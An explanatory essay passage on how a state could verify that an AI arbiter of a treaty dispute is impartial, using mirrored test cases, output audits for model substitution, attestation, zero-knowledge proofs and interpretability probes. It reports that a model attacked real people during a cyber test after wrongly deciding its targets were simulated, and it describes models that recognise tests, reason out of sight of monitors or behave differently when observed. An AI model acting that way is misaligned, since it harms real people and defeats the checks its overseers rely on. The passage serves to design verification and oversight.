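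Suspicion that the model knew it was being tested weakens a failed test less than a passed one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cyber test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. If the arbiter fails and A's company replies that the arbiter knew it was only a test, B should not accept the excuse.

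B can narrow this gap in several ways. Once the arbiter is in service, both governments could slip mirrored cases in among the real filings, matching them in format and length. They could ask a copy of the model to sort real files from test files, and worry less if it does no better than chance. They could also add peralice's line to half the cases. If the lean changes, the original pass deserves little trust. An unchanged lean is reassuring only if the model was not already treating every case as a test.

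Reading the arbiter's written reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could probably also suspect it is being tested without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because it so often voiced awareness of being tested. The treaty could let B decline to give a verdict in the same way, by counting such a test as "insufficient information".

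### Is the arbiter in service the one that passed?

State A could run a different model after the test. An operator with no political motive could also do this, because a compressed model is cheaper to run. State B has three ways to check whether the tested model is still the one running.

The cheapest way to check that the provider is running the promised model is to compare outputs. In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and uses its own copy of the promised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is. Legitimate differences in settings shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a common shift and counts the answers that still look odd. An audit takes a few minutes on one chip and costs less than $0.16 in fees. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in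 13 of 16 set-ups. But in one set-up, with long answers from the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution more than 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. Between 79% and 99% of the time, the audit also flagged a provider that added its own standing instructions. This is a nuisance for most users but useful to B, which needs to know about any new instruction.

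B would need the model's weights for this, and A's company may refuse to share them. A rival state could also swap models more selectively than a company trying to save money. If A swaps the model for one important ruling a year, a random sample of 200 answers will almost certainly miss it.

Hardware attestation, the signed hash that a secure enclave produces, can cover every ruling. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. The protection lowered throughput by about 3% with 64 requests at once and by 15% with a single request. The slowdown is small, but B has to trust the chip's maker instead of the operator, and B can't rely on an enclave that A hosts.

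The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. A's company would publish a hash-like commitment to the weights. With each ruling, it would supply a proof that those weights produced the ruling from the given case file. B could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the machine.

Such proofs were impractically slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter per weight and per token (a word or part of a word), partly because it used a faster chip. For its model of 32 billion weights, this is about 15 to 25 milliseconds per token. At 20 milliseconds per token, a case file of 50,000 tokens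 would take about 17 minutes, and probably longer, because part of the work grows faster than the length of the text. That is fast enough for an arbiter that rules a few times a year, but may be too slow for a verifier that reads thousands of records a day. *Sable*'s proofs do not yet hide the weights, but the paper describes another 2026 system, FlashProve, that hides them and takes a similar amount of time on short texts.

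Researchers have also built proofs of fairness itself. *FairZK* (2025) proved in 343 seconds that a model with 47 million weights met a mathematical definition of fairness. *Sable*'s model is about 700 times larger. FairZK's definition uses the weights and some summary information about the inputs, without testing a particular set of cases, so B would first have to agree that it captures what "fair" means for a treaty. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers models already in use. In its scheme, clients commit to their queries when they send them, so the company can't alter the record before an audit.

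A and B would probably get more from proving the acceptance test. At *Sable*'s rate, proving 1,380 rulings on cases of 2,000 tokens each would take about 15 hours of computing. B would then know that the committed weights produced the score, but not that the test used the right cases.

### What can change without new weights

Even a perfect proof about a model's weights does not cover the rest of the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A proof about the weights alone would apply equally to both, although they respond differently to some requests. Safeguards can also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its changelog shows that by 11 June the company had changed how one set of safeguards behaved.

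An arbiter's lean can change even if its software doesn't. A might file ten times as many documents as B in the library that the arbiter consults, or a war or change of government might make the arbiter's information about B out of date. The two governments should log a hash of everything the arbiter reads for each ruling and keep testing the arbiter between updates. Testing it on 50 new pairs a month would measure the lean only to within about 10 points, which is enough to catch a sudden large shift. Combining a year's 600 pairs would measure it to within 3 points, if the lean stayed constant.

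### What weights and training records add

In theory, a model can also contain hidden behaviour that outside testing cannot find, so B has good reason to ask for more than the right to submit test cases.

If B had the model's weights, it could run as many private tests as it liked and examine the model's internal activity during them. It might also be able to stop the model from recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. B could repeat the mirrored cases with such an adjustment and see whether the model favoured one state. The method worked on a model built for the experiment, so it is uncertain whether it would work on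 a commercial arbiter.

Training records could show which state's newspapers the model was trained on, what guidelines the raters followed, and whether the lean was already there before post-training. They can't show how large the finished model's lean is, and A's company could leave things out. Cryptographic proofs of training might eventually help with omissions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the covered calculations for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, but real training runs use trillions of tokens. Such a proof would also only confirm what the company did with its data, so B would still have to judge whether the data were balanced.

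Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents, could in principle reveal how the arbiter treats each country. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. A similar probe might detect whether the arbiter represents a state as trustworthy. Finding that the arbiter represents A and B differently would prove little, since it has to keep track of whose halls it is ruling on. The investigators would have to show that the difference affects the ruling, for example by altering that internal activity and running the case again.

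In the nearest demonstration, García-Ferrero and colleagues removed a Chinese model's political refusals by changing its internal activity. This shows that researchers can find and alter some of what controls a model's treatment of a politically sensitive subject. Failing to find a lean is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. For now, B could use interpretability to help expose a lean, but not to certify that there is none.

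### Nobody has proved human brokers impartial either

A's negotiators could reasonably reply that states let human arbitrators rule on their borders without sealed test sets or proofs, and have sometimes listened to mediators they knew favoured one side. B would be inconsistent if it demanded certainty from an AI broker but accepted a retired judge because of a good reputation.

The AI is easier to test because a fresh copy can judge the second version of a mirrored case without remembering the first, which no person can do. The governments could still measure people's lean by giving the two versions to different people. If 100 lawyers from other countries each judged 14 cases, there would be 700 judgements of each version, enough to measure the group's lean to within about 4.4 points, or less precisely if individual lawyers lean consistently one way. If the lawyers leaned 8 points towards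 the richer state, an AI that had passed at a 5-point margin would be an improvement over them on those cases. Measuring the lawyers' lean would also give A and B a less arbitrary way to choose the margin.

The AI compares less well with a human judge in other respects. A did not build the judge. B also has long experience of what sways people, such as money, nationality and ambition, and can look for signs of these in a candidate's past. B knows much less about what might sway a model on an unfamiliar case. A judge may also behave better under observation, but has a career to lose if a bias comes out later. The model has nothing to lose, and the company that does is answerable to A's government.

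Human arbitration also spreads the risk of bias across several people. Typically each state appoints one arbitrator, and a third comes from elsewhere. Different people hear different disputes, so their biases partly cancel out, whereas one model that heard 40 disputes would bring the same bias to all of them. State A could also alter a model overnight, but replacing or bribing an arbitrator takes longer and involves people who may reveal it.

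B should therefore compare a human panel, including its appointments and challenges, against an AI, including its tests, proofs and logs. B could reasonably accept the AI for the two halls if the test included many similar disputes and a human panel could reverse a bad ruling. It would have much less reason to accept the AI for a seizure at sea, because the test included three or four relevant cases and the ruling might start a war before anyone could review it.
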